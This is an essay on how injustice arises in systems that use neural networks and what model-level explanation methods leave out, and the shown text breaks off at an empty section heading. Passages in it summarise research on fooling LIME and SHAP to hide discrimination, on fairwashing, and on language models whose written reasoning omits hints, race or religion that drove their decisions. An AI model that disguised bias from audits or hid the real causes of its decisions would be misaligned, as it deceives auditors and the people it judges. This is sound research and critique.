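# How injustice arises in neural network systems, and what explaining the model leaves out

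## Neural networks, model explanations and structural injustice

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, which a computer sets by working through examples. Hospitals, lenders, employers, courts and public agencies use neural networks and simpler statistical models to estimate such things as how ill a patient will become, whether a borrower will repay, or which household an inspector should visit. Some of the resulting decisions are unjust. Researchers have developed methods to explain how a model arrives at its outputs, and one hope is that a good enough explanation would show where an injustice came from. Some philosophers, lawyers and computer scientists doubt this. They argue that the injustice arises outside the model, in its data, the institutions that act on its outputs, and the society behind both, so an explanation of the model alone will miss it.

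### From examples to a decision about a person

The input to a neural network is a list of numbers. For a loan applicant, these might be income, years at the current address and missed payments. The network is made of small calculations called units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple function, often one that turns negative sums into zero. A layer has many units, each with its own weights, and the outputs of one layer feed into the next until the last layer produces a score.

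At the start the weights are random and the scores are worthless. Training improves them with past cases for which somebody has already recorded the answer, a set-up that Andrus, Dean and colleagues (2021), in *AI Development for the Public Interest*, call perhaps the most prevalent form of machine learning. Write x for the input, w for all the weights together, f(x; w) for the score and y for the recorded answer. Training searches for the weights that make the average error over n past cases as small as possible:

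average error = (1/n) × [ error(f(x₁; w), y₁) + … + error(f(xₙ; w), yₙ) ]

The computer works out, for each weight, whether a slight increase would raise or lower this average. It then shifts every weight a little in the direction that lowers the average, and repeats the process many thousands of times. Developers then check the result on cases they held back. No one writes a rule such as "refuse people with two missed payments". If the finished network behaves as though it contained that rule, it does so because that behaviour reduced the error on past cases. The behaviour may depend on millions of weights at once, which is why there is demand for explanation methods.

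The target, the recorded answer y, is the only part of the formula that represents what the developers want, and it often doesn't match that exactly. For example, a lender would like to know who is reliable with money, but its files record who fell behind on payments. A network can predict very accurately who will fall behind and still mislead the lender about who is reliable.

A model's score affects people only when somebody acts on it. A bank might refuse everyone who scores below a cut-off it has chosen, or a clinic might give the score to a nurse who weighs it against what she sees. Someone also decides how many loans or clinic places are available. Andrus and colleagues point out that accurate predictions do not in general ensure good outcomes once people base decisions on them. So it helps to distinguish the model, which is the trained function alone, from the system, which is the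 model together with the people, data, rules and institutions that build it and act on its outputs.

A model-level explanation accounts for an output using only the model, its inputs and its internal workings. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) sorts current techniques into global methods, which describe a model's overall behaviour, and local methods, which deal with a single prediction. A borrower who is refused a loan might receive a local explanation that one fewer missed payment would have put her score above the cut-off. That may be true, but it doesn't necessarily tell her why she was in a position to miss the payment. To explain that, contributors to the debate borrow a concept from political philosophy.

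### Structural injustice and the case of Sandy

Young (2003), in *Political Responsibility and Structural Injustice*, introduces the concept with an invented case. Sandy, a white single mother of two, works as a sales clerk in a suburban mall and spends more than three hours a day on buses. A developer buys her building to convert it into condominiums, so she looks for an apartment nearer work. The few near the mall are very expensive, and most of the suburban ones she can afford are on the far side of the city. She decides she needs a car and puts her savings into the down payment. The wait for a housing subsidy is about two years. After two months she settles for a one-bedroom apartment forty-five minutes' drive from her job, then learns that the landlord wants three months' rent as a deposit, which is the usual policy. She no longer has the money, and she and her children face homelessness.

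Nobody in the story wants to harm Sandy, and the agent at the apartment-finding service even goes out of his way to help her. Young still calls her situation an injustice, because Sandy did nothing to deserve it and it isn't just bad luck. Anyone could predict that a housing market run this way, without large-scale non-profit building, would leave some people in her position. The causes are social and lie in the ordinary conduct of renters, buyers, lenders, brokers, developers, planners and regulators.

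Young uses "structure" to mean the rules and routines of institutions, the resources people can draw on, and physical things such as roads and buildings, which together form the conditions in which people act. These conditions come from earlier actions and shape later ones. Sandy wants to live in the suburbs partly because other people do. Their preference brings better schools and shops to the suburbs and draws residents and money away from some city neighbourhoods, which then become as unattractive as people had assumed. Through the market, these shared judgements lead to rents that Sandy can't afford. Highways and rail lines keep this pattern in place for decades. Someone who buys a renovated condominium downtown contributes to these conditions, but no one can show that the purchase made Sandy's landlord sell.

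Young's 2011 book gives a fuller definition, which *Algorithmic Fairness and Structural Injustice* (Kasirzadeh, 2022) applies to algorithms. Structural injustice exists when social processes put large groups of people under a systematic threat of domination, or deprive them of the means to develop and use their capacities, while giving others power over them or a wide range of opportunities. It arises as many people and institutions pursue their own goals, mostly within accepted rules.

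Philosophers have disputed how far Sandy's situation arises without wrongdoing. *State mediated structural injustice* (2025), a post on the American Philosophical Association's blog, objects that Young hardly considers the law, even though somebody enacted the rules that let a landlord evict a mother of two and the welfare rules that failed to protect her. Maeve McKeown makes a similar point in a chapter of Browne and McKeown's *What Is Structural Injustice?* (2024). She reserves the label "pure" for injustices that nobody intends, foresees or can remedy, and doubts that there are many. She calls an injustice "avoidable" when powerful agents could remedy it but don't, and "deliberate" when they perpetuate it because they profit from it. She counts housing deprivation as avoidable, citing a legal-aid programme in the South Bronx that prevented eviction in 86 per cent of its cases between 2005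 and 2008. In the same volume, Jude Browne, by contrast, treats untraceability as a defining feature of structural injustice.

McKeown seems to have the stronger argument where AI is concerned. Unlike one condominium buyer among thousands, a vendor that sells a scoring model to hundreds of hospitals can often foresee what its product will do and change it. An injustice can therefore be structural even though some of the people involved could have prevented it.

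A refused loan shows how structural injustice differs from other kinds of wrong. If a manager told the engineers to mark down applicants from a certain district because of who lives there, that would be deliberate discrimination, and an investigator could explain the refusal by finding the instruction. If the network gave the applicant a low score although people with her record repay as often as anyone, the model would be mispredicting repayment, and better training would fix it. In a third case, nobody gave such an instruction and the score is accurate. People in her district do miss more payments, because local jobs pay badly and rent uses up their savings. The lender obeys the law and the engineers did competent work. She still can't borrow the money for the car that would get her to a better job, and making the model more accurate would make her refusal more certain.

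Real cases mix these. Himmelreich and Lim observe in *AI and Structural Injustice* that the wrong in intentional racism is relatively easy to explain, whereas structural causes also work through people who mean well. A doctor may respond less to Black patients because of habits of thought she has never examined, and the hospital may be further from where they live. Either way, a network will train on records that show less treatment for these patients.

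### The thesis and its two versions

The thesis about explanation is that model-level explanation cannot account for injustices in the use of neural networks, because these injustices arise in the system and not in the model alone.

Even if an injustice originates outside a neural network, concluding that examining the network cannot explain it requires a further premise. A cause can lie outside a thing and still leave marks from which a careful person could infer it, as a geologist does with a scratched rock. Training data come from the social world, so a network's weights might hold such marks. The further premise must be either that the marks are missing or that reading them takes knowledge that cannot be gained by examining the model.

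The first of these has some support. *Causal Humility* (2026), a paper on causal models in fairness research, lists mechanisms that can shape outcomes without appearing in the available data, including inherited wealth, past exclusion and neighbourhood segregation. A causal model that omits them may be coherent and technically well supported but still incomplete. The danger is that someone will take a mechanism's absence from the model as evidence that it doesn't matter. The same goes for prediction models. An explanation method that divides a borrower's score among her recorded features can assign a share to her postcode, but not to the closure of a bank branch there unless the data include it.

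The modest version of the thesis holds that some injustices need more than the model to explain them, and one good example is enough to establish it. Smart and Kasirzadeh (2024) defend this version in *Beyond Model Interpretability*, where they write that interpreting outputs in certain domains "could require" an appeal to social structures. The strong version holds that model-level explanation never suffices, so one good counterexample would refute it. A penalty deliberately planted on one group, which an inspector could read off the weights, may be such a counterexample, though a defender of the strong version will reply that the weights don't reveal who planted it or why it wrongs anybody.

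Neither version makes model-level explanation useless. *Beyond Explanation* (2026) accepts that explanations serve legitimate functions and argues only that they are not enough for a person who wants to contest a decision. Which version is true still matters considerably to regulators. If the strong version is true, a regulator who demands an explanation of the model will never get everything needed to account for an injustice. If only the modest version is true, the explanation will sometimes be enough, and the regulator has to learn to recognise when it is not.

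### Where the argument comes from

The claim about origin is older than the current wave of neural networks. In *Bias in Computer Systems* (1996), Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum called a system biased if it discriminates systematically and unfairly against some people in favour of others. A random fault is therefore not bias, and neither is a systematic error that treats nobody unfairly. They distinguished three kinds of bias. Preexisting bias enters from society and its institutions. Technical bias comes from the limits of the technology, as when a small screen forces a flight-booking program to put one airline's flights first. Emergent bias appears only once people use a system in a setting that its designers did not foresee. Friedman and Nissenbaum were writing about computer systems in general, many of which followed rules that programmers wrote by hand, but their scheme readily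 applies to neural networks because preexisting and emergent bias don't depend on how the program computes.

As machine learning spread, computer scientists took up a narrower version of the problem. They wrote mathematical criteria for fairness, such as equal error rates across groups, and changed the data, the training or the outputs until a model met them. Critics soon objected that this left out the source of the injustice. In *Algorithmic Injustices*, Birhane and Cummins (2019) granted that technical fixes are necessary but warned that they can hide bias and give the illusion of a solution. They argued that before building a model to predict crime, one should ask why the patterns in the crime data exist.

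In *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019) traced the fault to abstraction, the habit of describing a program by its inputs and outputs and ignoring where they come from and where they go. The most basic of the five "traps" they describe is the framing trap, the failure to model the whole system over which a criterion such as fairness is supposed to hold. Researchers can draw the system's boundary in three places. If they draw it around the algorithm alone, they can ask whether outputs match the recorded answers, but they can't define fairness. If they include the data, they can also question the choice of inputs and target, and most work on fair machine learning stops there. Only a boundary that also includes the people and institutions covers the system whose fairness is in dispute.

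Their example is the risk score that an American judge sees when deciding whether to hold a defendant before trial. Such tools are typically simpler than neural networks, but the argument still applies because it concerns what happens after the score appears. The tool predicts whether the defendant will fail to appear in court. The court then releases the person, sets bail or orders detention, and people would judge the court's fairness by those outcomes. Judges do not follow the scores consistently. In a hypothetical court with two groups of 100 defendants, the tool recommends detention for 20 people in each group. The judge accepts all 20 recommendations for one group but only 10 for the other. Twice as many people are then jailed from the first group, even though the tool itself still meets its guarantee of equal treatment.

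Selbst and colleagues conclude from this that fairness is a property of social and legal systems, and that ascribing it to a piece of technology apart from its context is a "category error". This sweeping conclusion is close to the strong version. The example shows only that a guarantee about a model can fail for the court, and that one has to study the judge to find out whether it does. It doesn't show that the problem always lies with the judge.

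Kasirzadeh brought Young into the discussion at length. She starts with the dispute over COMPAS, a risk-assessment tool used in American criminal courts (again a statistical score, not a neural network). In 2016, ProPublica reporters found that among defendants who did not reoffend, the tool had marked Black people as high risk about twice as often as white people. Its defenders replied that at each score, Black and white defendants reoffended at about the same rate. In Kasirzadeh's view, both sides assume that justice is a matter of how the algorithm distributes errors or scores among groups at the point where it operates. She calls this a local conception of distributive justice and says it leaves out the processes that shaped people's circumstances before the algorithm was applied to them.

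She makes the point with an example based on Sandy. Mandy, a low-paid single mother of two, lives in a city where a technology company's well-paid staff have driven up housing prices. Her landlord evicts her to renovate and raise the rent, and she applies for a loan. Under public pressure, the company has made the lending algorithm satisfy a criterion of equal opportunity, which usually requires that applicants who would repay have the same chance of approval whatever their group. Mandy gets the maximum amount. Rents do not fall, she will probably sink into debt, and the company boasts in a press release that it has "operationalized social justice".

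Mandy's story works as an argument against relying on fairness metrics alone. It is weaker evidence that algorithms produce structural injustice, because the algorithm harms Mandy only by lending to her, and the debt is Kasirzadeh's supposition. Unlike Sandy's case, Mandy's also has a culprit of sorts, the company, so it fits McKeown's "avoidable" category better than the picture of blameless people following the rules.

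More recent work tries to measure the missing context. *Beyond Sensitive Attributes, ML Fairness Should Quantify Structural Injustice via Social Determinants* (2025) proposes measuring social determinants, which are contextual variables, such as the quality of a district's schools, that shape people's lives without belonging to any one person. It uses a theoretical model of college admissions, US census data and a study of breast cancer screening to argue that corrections aimed only at attributes such as race or sex can create new structural injustices. If the proposal succeeds, the data will include some of the context it now omits, and the strong version of the argument will be weaker.

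Most of this literature was about fairness metrics. Smart and Kasirzadeh moved the argument to explanations, which is natural enough, since a metric and a model-level explanation both leave out whatever lies beyond the model and its data. But a metric is meant to certify that an outcome is fair, while an explanation only has to show how the output came about, and it might do that well even where the metric fails.

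## What explanation methods compute from a model

An explanation can fail by misdescribing the model, or by describing it correctly but leaving out what else produced the decision. Telling these failures apart requires knowing what each method takes as input and what it calculates. A small example, adapted from one that Smart and Kasirzadeh invented, shows the arithmetic.

An employer ranks applicants with a score that adds 0.04 for each year of experience and subtracts 0.10 for each year of career gap. The average applicant has eight years of experience and a one-year gap, for a score of 0.32 − 0.10 = 0.22. One candidate has seven years of experience and a gap of two and a half years, for a score of 0.28 − 0.25 = 0.03. She wants to know why she scored 0.19 below the average. Because this score is a linear formula, much simpler than a neural network, each explanation method's output can be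 checked against the truth.

### Dividing a score among its inputs

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, a feature attribution method that assigns each input feature a share of the model's output. It uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among the players. Here the players are the features, and the winnings are the difference between this candidate's score and the average score. SHAP requires the model, the candidate's record and a set of background records that determine the average score.

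The idea is to learn the candidate's features one at a time and watch the expected score move. Let F be the set of all features and v(S) the score one would expect knowing only the features in the set S. The share of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ over all S ⊆ F∖{i} of [ |S|! (|F| − |S| − 1)! / |F|! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The second bracket is the change in the expected score when feature i is added to the known features in S. The first bracket is the fraction of all feature orderings in which exactly the features in S come before i. So φᵢ is the average change over all orderings.

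The two features can be learned in two orders. Starting from 0.22, learning the candidate's experience first brings the expected score to 0.18, a change of −0.04, and then learning her gap brings it to 0.03, a change of −0.15. In the reverse order, learning her gap brings the expected score to 0.07 and then learning her experience brings it to 0.03, so each feature's change is the same. SHAP therefore gives −0.04 for experience and −0.15 for the gap, which add up to −0.19. For any linear model with independent features, the formula simplifies to weight × (value − average value), as Lundberg and Lee note and *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) restates.

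In a neural network, the effect of one feature usually depends on the others. Suppose the model subtracts a further 0.06 for anyone who has both less than eight years' experience and a gap of more than two years. If we fill in unknown features with the average applicant's values, each feature's effect now depends on the order in which we learn them. The gap lowers the output by 0.15 if we learn it first and by 0.21 if we learn it second, while experience lowers it by 0.04 or 0.10. SHAP averages these and gives −0.07 for experience and −0.18 for the gap, which assigns half of the joint penalty to each feature. This equal split comes from the Shapley rule, not from anything in the model. Lundberg and Lee defend the rule by proving that no other additive division meets three conditions. The shares must add up to the output, a missing feature must get zero, and a feature's share must not fall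 when the model changes so that the feature contributes more. An exact calculation needs v(S) for every subset of features, and 30 features have more than a billion subsets, so in practice software estimates the shares from a sample.

The assumption of independent features matters to anyone looking for injustice. Suppose the candidate's record also states her sex, which does not enter the score. Half the applicants are women, whose average gap is 1.5 years, while the men's is 0.5 years. If the software fills in an unknown gap from all applicants, learning that she is a woman changes nothing, so sex gets zero and the gap keeps its −0.15. If it fills in the average gap among women, learning her sex before her gap lowers the expected score by 0.05. Averaged over the orders in which the features can be revealed, sex gets −0.025 and the gap −0.125.

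The independent version describes the formula more literally, but the conditional version shows that the gap is a proxy feature, an input that correlates with a protected attribute and can stand in for it. A protected attribute is a characteristic, such as sex, on which the law restricts unequal treatment. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP by the conditional version but offer independence as an assumption that simplifies the computation. Correlation also causes problems without SHAP. Mumuni and Mumuni (2025), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, point out that when features depend on one another, the coefficients of a plain linear model no longer adequately show each feature's contribution.

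### Slopes, pixels and the smallest change

LIME needs only the candidate's record and the ability to run the model. The software invents records near hers by adding random noise, obtains the model's score for each, and fits a simple model g, usually a linear one, that minimises

Σ π(x′) × [ f(x′) − g(x′) ]² + Ω(g)

Here f is the original model and x′ is an invented record. The weight π(x′) is larger for records close to the candidate's, and Ω(g) is a penalty for complexity, such as the number of features g uses. LIME outputs the weights in g. For the hiring score, the best-fitting line is the score itself, so LIME gives about 0.04 for experience and −0.10 for the gap. Each of these is a slope, the change in the score for one more year. SHAP's −0.04 for experience is how far the candidate's seven years put her below the average. A reader who doesn't know the difference could easily think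 the two numbers for experience contradict each other.

A saliency map colours the pixels in an image that most influence a network's output. The computer measures this influence by calculating the gradient, which is how fast the output would change with a slight change in each pixel. For a picture that a network labels "dog", the map might highlight the ears and tail. A variant called Integrated Gradients adds up the gradients along a straight path from a baseline image, often an all-black one, to the real image, then multiplies each pixel's total by the difference in that pixel between the two images.

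Someone has to choose the baseline, and the choice can change whether a feature appears to help or hurt the candidate. For the hiring score, with the average applicant as the baseline, Integrated Gradients gives −0.04 for experience and −0.15 for the gap, the same values as SHAP. With a blank application as the baseline, where every feature is zero years, it gives +0.28 for experience and −0.25 for the gap. Both explanations are correct, even though experience counts against the candidate in the first and in her favour in the second.

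A counterfactual explanation states which change to the input would have changed the output. Finding one requires the model, the record, a cut-off and a measure of distance that determines which changes count as small. If the employer interviews everyone who scores at least 0.10, the candidate is 0.07 short, so she would have needed another 1.75 years of experience or a gap 0.7 years shorter. She can't shorten a gap that has already happened, but the calculation allows that change unless the developer excludes it.

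There are usually several counterfactuals, so whoever gives the explanation can choose which one to present. *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* (2023) describes a hypothetical bank that favours one demographic group without justification. The bank could tell a refused applicant that she would have got the loan with twice the income, and not mention that she would also have got it if she belonged to the favoured group.

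### Internal features and written reasoning

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of a network's internal activations and weights to find out how it computes its outputs. The activations are the numbers that units pass on while the network processes an example. Single units are hard to interpret. Smart and Kasirzadeh mention one in a language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Researchers therefore look for patterns across many units that each correspond to one concept, and call these patterns "features", in another sense of the word. Each pattern is a direction in the space of activations.

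A sparse autoencoder is a tool for finding these directions. It is a second, simpler network that learns to rebuild each list of activations, a, from a large dictionary of directions d₁, d₂ and so on, using few of them at a time. Training minimises

‖ a − (c₁d₁ + c₂d₂ + …) ‖² + λ × ( |c₁| + |c₂| + … )

The first term grows when the reconstruction is poor, and the second grows when many directions are used. Researchers then collect the texts that give a direction a large coefficient c and name the concept those texts seem to share. A circuit is a group of connected units or features that carry out a step of the computation. Researchers test a proposed circuit by altering its parts and checking whether the output changes as they predicted. The hiring score has only two weights, so these methods would find nothing more in it. A network that reads whole CVs might have a direction for career gaps,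 or one for sex that no developer put there.

A language model's written reasoning is part of its output, not something calculated from the network. The model receives a CV and an instruction, then generates step-by-step text, known as a chain of thought, followed by a decision. The text can influence the decision, because the model processes it when generating the decision, but it may leave out other influences.

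### What the methods never receive

| Method | What goes in | What comes out | What never goes in |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | Model, one record, background records | A share of the score for each input | Why developers chose the target; people absent from the background records; what the employer does with the score |
| LIME | Model, one record, invented neighbours | Weights of a simple local model | Why developers chose the target; every real person except the candidate; what the employer does with the score |
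| Saliency map | Network, one image, sometimes a baseline | The influence of each pixel | Why developers chose the target; people missing from the training images; what anyone does with the output |
| Counterfactual explanation | Model, one record, cut-off, distance measure | The smallest change that alters the result | Why developers chose the target; people missing from the data; the reason for the cut-off and what follows from the result |
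| Mechanistic interpretability | Weights, activations on many examples | Internal features and circuits | Why developers chose the target; people missing from the training data; what anyone does with the output |
| Written reasoning | The prompt | Text that gives reasons | Whatever the prompt omits, usually all of the above |

Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation describes what the model really does. The candidate's −0.15 for her career gap is perfectly faithful, but it doesn't explain why the model subtracts 0.10 for a year's gap. In Smart and Kasirzadeh's version of the story, the company trained its model on its own hiring records from 2000 to 2020, in which 85 per cent of the executives were men. Forty per cent of the female candidates had career gaps, averaging 2.5 years, compared with 10 per cent of the male candidates, averaging one year. The women's gaps often fell at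 childbearing ages. The Shapley formula includes none of this, so a better algorithm for computing Shapley values would make the −0.15 more precise without explaining it.

This is a limit of SHAP's scope rather than a fault in the method, and it becomes a problem only when someone uses the explanation to account for an injustice. Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) observe in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* that "explanation" in this field generally refers to how a model works, not how the world works. Unfaithfulness is a separate problem, in which the explanation gets the model itself wrong. Better methods could fix that, but they couldn't supply the history of the hiring records, except for any traces of it in the weights, because that history was never among their inputs. Someone could add it, but the result would no longer be a model-level explanation.

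Results showing that explanations can be unfaithful to a model matter because an explanation may fail to reveal an injustice even when it lies in the model. Critics often mistake these results, such as the finding that SHAP is easy to fool, for evidence that injustice lies outside the model.

### Explanations made to hide a bias

LIME and SHAP both depend on invented records, many of which look unlike any real person's. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) used this to attack both methods in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*. They paired a rule that decided on race or sex alone with a harmless rule that used an unrelated feature. They then trained a detector to tell real records from invented ones, and sent the real records to the discriminatory rule and the invented ones to the harmless rule. As a result, the explanation methods mostly measured the harmless rule, which decided hardly any real person's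 case.

Slack and colleagues tested this on records of 6,172 Florida defendants, 1,994 American communities and 1,000 German loan applicants. With LIME, the unrelated feature replaced race as the most important feature for every held-out defendant and community, and replaced sex for 91 per cent of the loan applicants. The attack worked slightly less often against SHAP, succeeding for 84 per cent of the defendants, all of the communities and 85 per cent of the loan applicants. When the harmless rule used two features, the success rate fell to 67 per cent for defendants and 71 per cent for communities. The team attributes this to the requirement that SHAP's shares add up, which tends to spread them over several features.

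The disguise also made the discrimination less consistent. The version built to fool SHAP sometimes misclassified real records as invented ones, and its decisions matched the discriminatory rule in only 75 to 91 per cent of held-out cases, depending on the data.

The biased model here was a single hand-written rule, not a neural network. The attack also works on neural networks because it wraps around any classifier without changing its internals, but the success rates may differ. Someone has to set up the attack deliberately, and an inspector who could read the code would presumably find the detector. *SHLIME* (2025) proposes a technical defence.

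Cheating is possible without touching the model at all. Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019), in *Fairwashing*, gave this practice its name, which they define as promoting the false perception that a model respects some ethical values. Their explanations are short lists of if-then rules that imitate the model. A company facing complaints can search through many such lists for one that minimises

(1 − β) × disagreement with the model + β × unfairness + λ × number of rules

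Unfairness here means the difference between two groups' rates of favourable predictions, and β sets how much weight the search gives to looking fair. The main tests used random forests, which combine many decision trees. One forest used American census data to predict whether people earned more than $50,000, and its rates for men and women differed by 0.13. The search found a rule list that agreed with the forest on 90.8 per cent of people but had a difference of only 0.058. When an audit ranked features by importance, being male came second in the forest and last in the rule list. The search also succeeded with a neural network.

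For the Florida defendants the results were weaker. The best rule list cut the difference between racial groups from 0.17 to 0.080, but it agreed with the model on only 74.8 per cent of people. A lawyer who compared it with the actual predictions would find that it differed from the model on about one defendant in four. Explanations for individuals are harder to challenge. With β at 0.9, the search found, for every rejected woman tested in the census data, a rule list that gave the same result as the model in her case and showed no unfairness among people similar to her. She could not detect the trick from her own explanation. A follow-up paper, *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* (Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues, 2021), showed that such explanations can also fit people outside the group they were made for and can transfer to other models, which makes detection harder still.

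### Correct attributions and wrong conclusions

An explanation given honestly can also mislead. A candidate who sees −0.04 next to "experience" will probably conclude that more experience would raise her score. She would be right about the linear hiring score, but *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proved that this inference can be worthless for neural networks.

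The theorem covers every attribution method that is complete and linear. A method is complete if the shares it assigns to the features add up to the difference between the model's output for a given input and the model's average output. It is linear if, when the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, each feature's share depends only on its own function. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties.

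A model whose score depends only on experience shows why this happens. Completeness forces the share for experience to equal the candidate's score minus the average score. If that difference is −0.04, the share is −0.04 whether the score rises or falls with experience around the candidate's seven years. A neural network is flexible enough to produce either slope there while keeping the same average through its scores elsewhere.

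The general result concerns anyone who uses attributions to decide between two hypotheses about the model's behaviour near a person, for instance that more experience raises the score or that it lowers it. Call the hypotheses A and B. Specificity is the rate at which a test correctly keeps A when A is true, and sensitivity is the rate at which it correctly switches to B when B is true, each taken over the worst case. For every test that uses only the attributions,

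specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Tossing a coin achieves equality, so no such test can guarantee better than guessing. The theorem requires a model class that includes simple piecewise linear functions, a condition ordinary neural networks satisfy, and background records that extend beyond the candidate's immediate neighbourhood.

Because a worst case might never arise in practice, Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments, training ten networks on each of eight standard datasets. They tested how well explanation methods could tell whether raising a feature's value would increase the output, and whether the output responded to the feature at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did little better than chance. Plain gradients and LIME could do better on tabular data, but every method performed close to chance on images.

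A user can find out what another year of experience would do simply by changing the seven to an eight and running the model again. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend this kind of repeated querying once the user has settled on a definite question. The attributions were not false, but they described distance from the average, and the user wanted to know the effect of a change.

### Written reasoning that omits the cause

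Researchers usually test written reasoning by planting a hint in a question, such as a remark that an expert favours option B. They then take the cases in which the hint changed the model's answer and count how often the reasoning mentions the hint. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, found that DeepSeek-R1, a language model trained to reason at length, described the hint's influence 59 per cent of the time, compared with 7 per cent for a DeepSeek model without that training.

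Richard Young's *Lie to Me* (2026) extended the test to twelve reasoning models with downloadable weights and 498 multiple-choice questions. The rate at which the models acknowledged influential hints ranged from 39.7 to 89.9 per cent, and training method and model family predicted it better than size did. A keyword count found acknowledgements in about 87.5 per cent of the reasoning texts but only 28.6 per cent of the final answers. A refused applicant who receives only the final answer would therefore get the less faithful part of the model's output.

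These percentages depend heavily on how researchers measure them. Richard Young cites an earlier study by Chen and colleagues that put DeepSeek-R1 at 39 per cent, compared with Chua and Evans's figure of 59 per cent. He also notes that when the same 10,276 responses were classified in three ways, the overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found unfaithful reasoning on standard test questions without planted hints, so the problem is not just a product of the hints.

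Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, gave language models CVs that differed only in signs of race or sex, along with instructions not to discriminate. The instructions worked in simple test settings. But when the researchers added realistic details, such as a company's description of its culture or an order to accept only the top tenth of candidates, interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points, favouring Black candidates over white candidates and women over men. They then examined 63 CVs for which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the demographic signal, and found that the model's reasoning did not acknowledge race or sex for any of them.

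Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, automated the search for such omissions. A language model proposes factors that might matter, and the software writes pairs of applications that differ in one of them. It flags a factor if decisions shift significantly in one direction and the reasoning mentions the factor in no more than 30 per cent of the pairs where the decision flipped. The researchers tested seven models on hiring, loan and university admission decisions.

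Two loan applications differed only in a sentence about religion. Claude Sonnet 4 rejected one because of the applicant's debt-to-income ratio and approved the other, reasoning that good credit outweighed the same ratio. Across 2,500 applications, it approved members of minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, and it mentioned religion in its reasoning in 12.4 per cent of the cases where the decision flipped. The unmentioned effects of sex and race consistently favoured women and minority applicants. Some models also favoured applicants who wrote formally or had better English, preferences that earlier hand-made tests for demographic bias had not covered.

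Arcuschin and colleagues use "bias" to mean any systematic shift and leave open whether a given shift is unfair. Their method can miss many biases because it tests only factors that a language model proposes. When they planted secret biases in a model to check the method, it caught 85 per cent of them. Grok 4.1 Fast's reasoning included open speculation about applicants' backgrounds. Thirty factors swayed at least one of the other six models without being cited often enough in its reasoning. Grok's reasoning cited 10 of these too often for them to count as hidden, and another 17 had no significant effect on its decisions. Citing such factors makes a model's reasoning more faithful without making its decisions fairer.

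Unfaithful reasoning is at least partly curable, because one can look inside the model instead. Karvonen and Marks took a separate set of artificial prompts and averaged a model's activations for Black applicants and for white applicants. The difference between the averages, after some rescaling, gave them a direction u for race, and they found one for sex in the same way. While the model was judging real CVs, they moved every list of activations v along u to the midpoint b between the two groups:

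v′ = v − (v·u − b) × u

Editing the four open models typically reduced the gap in interview rates to below one percentage point, and always kept it below 2.5 points. The edit worked even when the only clue to race was membership of a historically Black college's alumni network. It lowered scores on a test of general knowledge by 0.1 to 3.7 points. These results are good evidence that the decisions depended on those directions, even though nothing in the written reasoning indicated this.

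Karvonen and Marks suspected that language about diversity in one company's description of its culture caused the preference, so they deleted it and ran three commercial models again. The preference persisted at about the same strength. Knowing the direction u is enough to suppress such a preference in a model that one can edit, but not to tell whether the preference came from the original training text, the developer's later training, or the model's response to an instruction not to discriminate.

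## How the choice of what to predict creates injustice

An accurate model can lead to unjust decisions if the target it predicts is a poor stand-in for what its users care about. The fault then lies in the developers' choice of target, which they made before training began.

### From a vague aim to a recorded target

A hospital may want to find the patients who most need help, but no hospital database has a column for need, so developers have to pick something the database does contain and have the model predict that instead. Data scientists usually have to start with data collected for another purpose, whereas in textbook measurement a researcher defines a concept and designs a test for it before collecting any data. For *Measurement as Bricolage*, Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues (2025) interviewed fifteen data scientists, eight in education and seven in health care. They found that data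 scientists try one candidate target after another, or merge several into one, until the result seems good enough. The interviewees weighed how well a target captured the concept against four other criteria, which a target can meet even if it captures the concept badly: how simple it was, how well a model could predict it, whether it would carry over to other settings and what resources it required.

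In *Problem Formulation and Fairness*, Passi and Barocas (2019) describe how a company chose what to predict. One of them worked there for six months as a data scientist. One of its subsidiaries, which they call CarCorp, collected details of people with poor credit who wanted to finance a car, and sold these "leads" to dealers. Its project manager wanted better leads so that dealers would keep buying them. The staff agreed that a good lead was someone a dealer would finance, and planned to predict each dealer's decisions. But few dealers shared their decisions with CarCorp. The company had credit scores for about a tenth of its leads, though only as ranges, and the common belief was that a score above 500 greatly improved a person's chances of getting a loan. So the target became whether someone's score was above 500. Each substitution was sensible given the data, and together they made credit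 score the measure of a lead's quality.

A model of dealers' decisions would have given most borrowers a chance with some dealer, but it would also have repeated the dealers' prejudices. The credit-score model might have pushed dealers to consider people they used to overlook, but it would have hidden everyone below 500, including people whom some dealers would have financed. Passi and Barocas don't think either target is clearly fairer, and they report that the team never explicitly debated the ethics of the choice. CarCorp eventually halted the project because its models did little better than chance on scores close to 500, so the case is good evidence of how companies choose a target, but not of harm to borrowers.

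Sometimes the injustice comes from the client's aim, even when the target fits that aim perfectly. Passi and Barocas cite American universities that predict how large a discount would persuade each applicant to enrol. A university can take a $20,000 scholarship that would have covered one poor student's tuition, split it among four wealthier students who will pay the rest of their fees, and gain $240,000 over four years. Measuring students' responses to price more accurately would not help the poor student.

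In other cases the aim is defensible but the records don't capture it. Coston (2026), in *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms*, gives the example of Britain's Department for Work and Pensions, which wanted to find fraudulent benefit claims. Fraud depends on intent, which is hard to establish, so the department had its algorithm predict whether a claim contained an inaccuracy. That puts honest mistakes in the same category as fraud. Independent investigations later found that the algorithm's errors differed systematically by characteristics including age and disability.

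### A care programme that selected patients by cost

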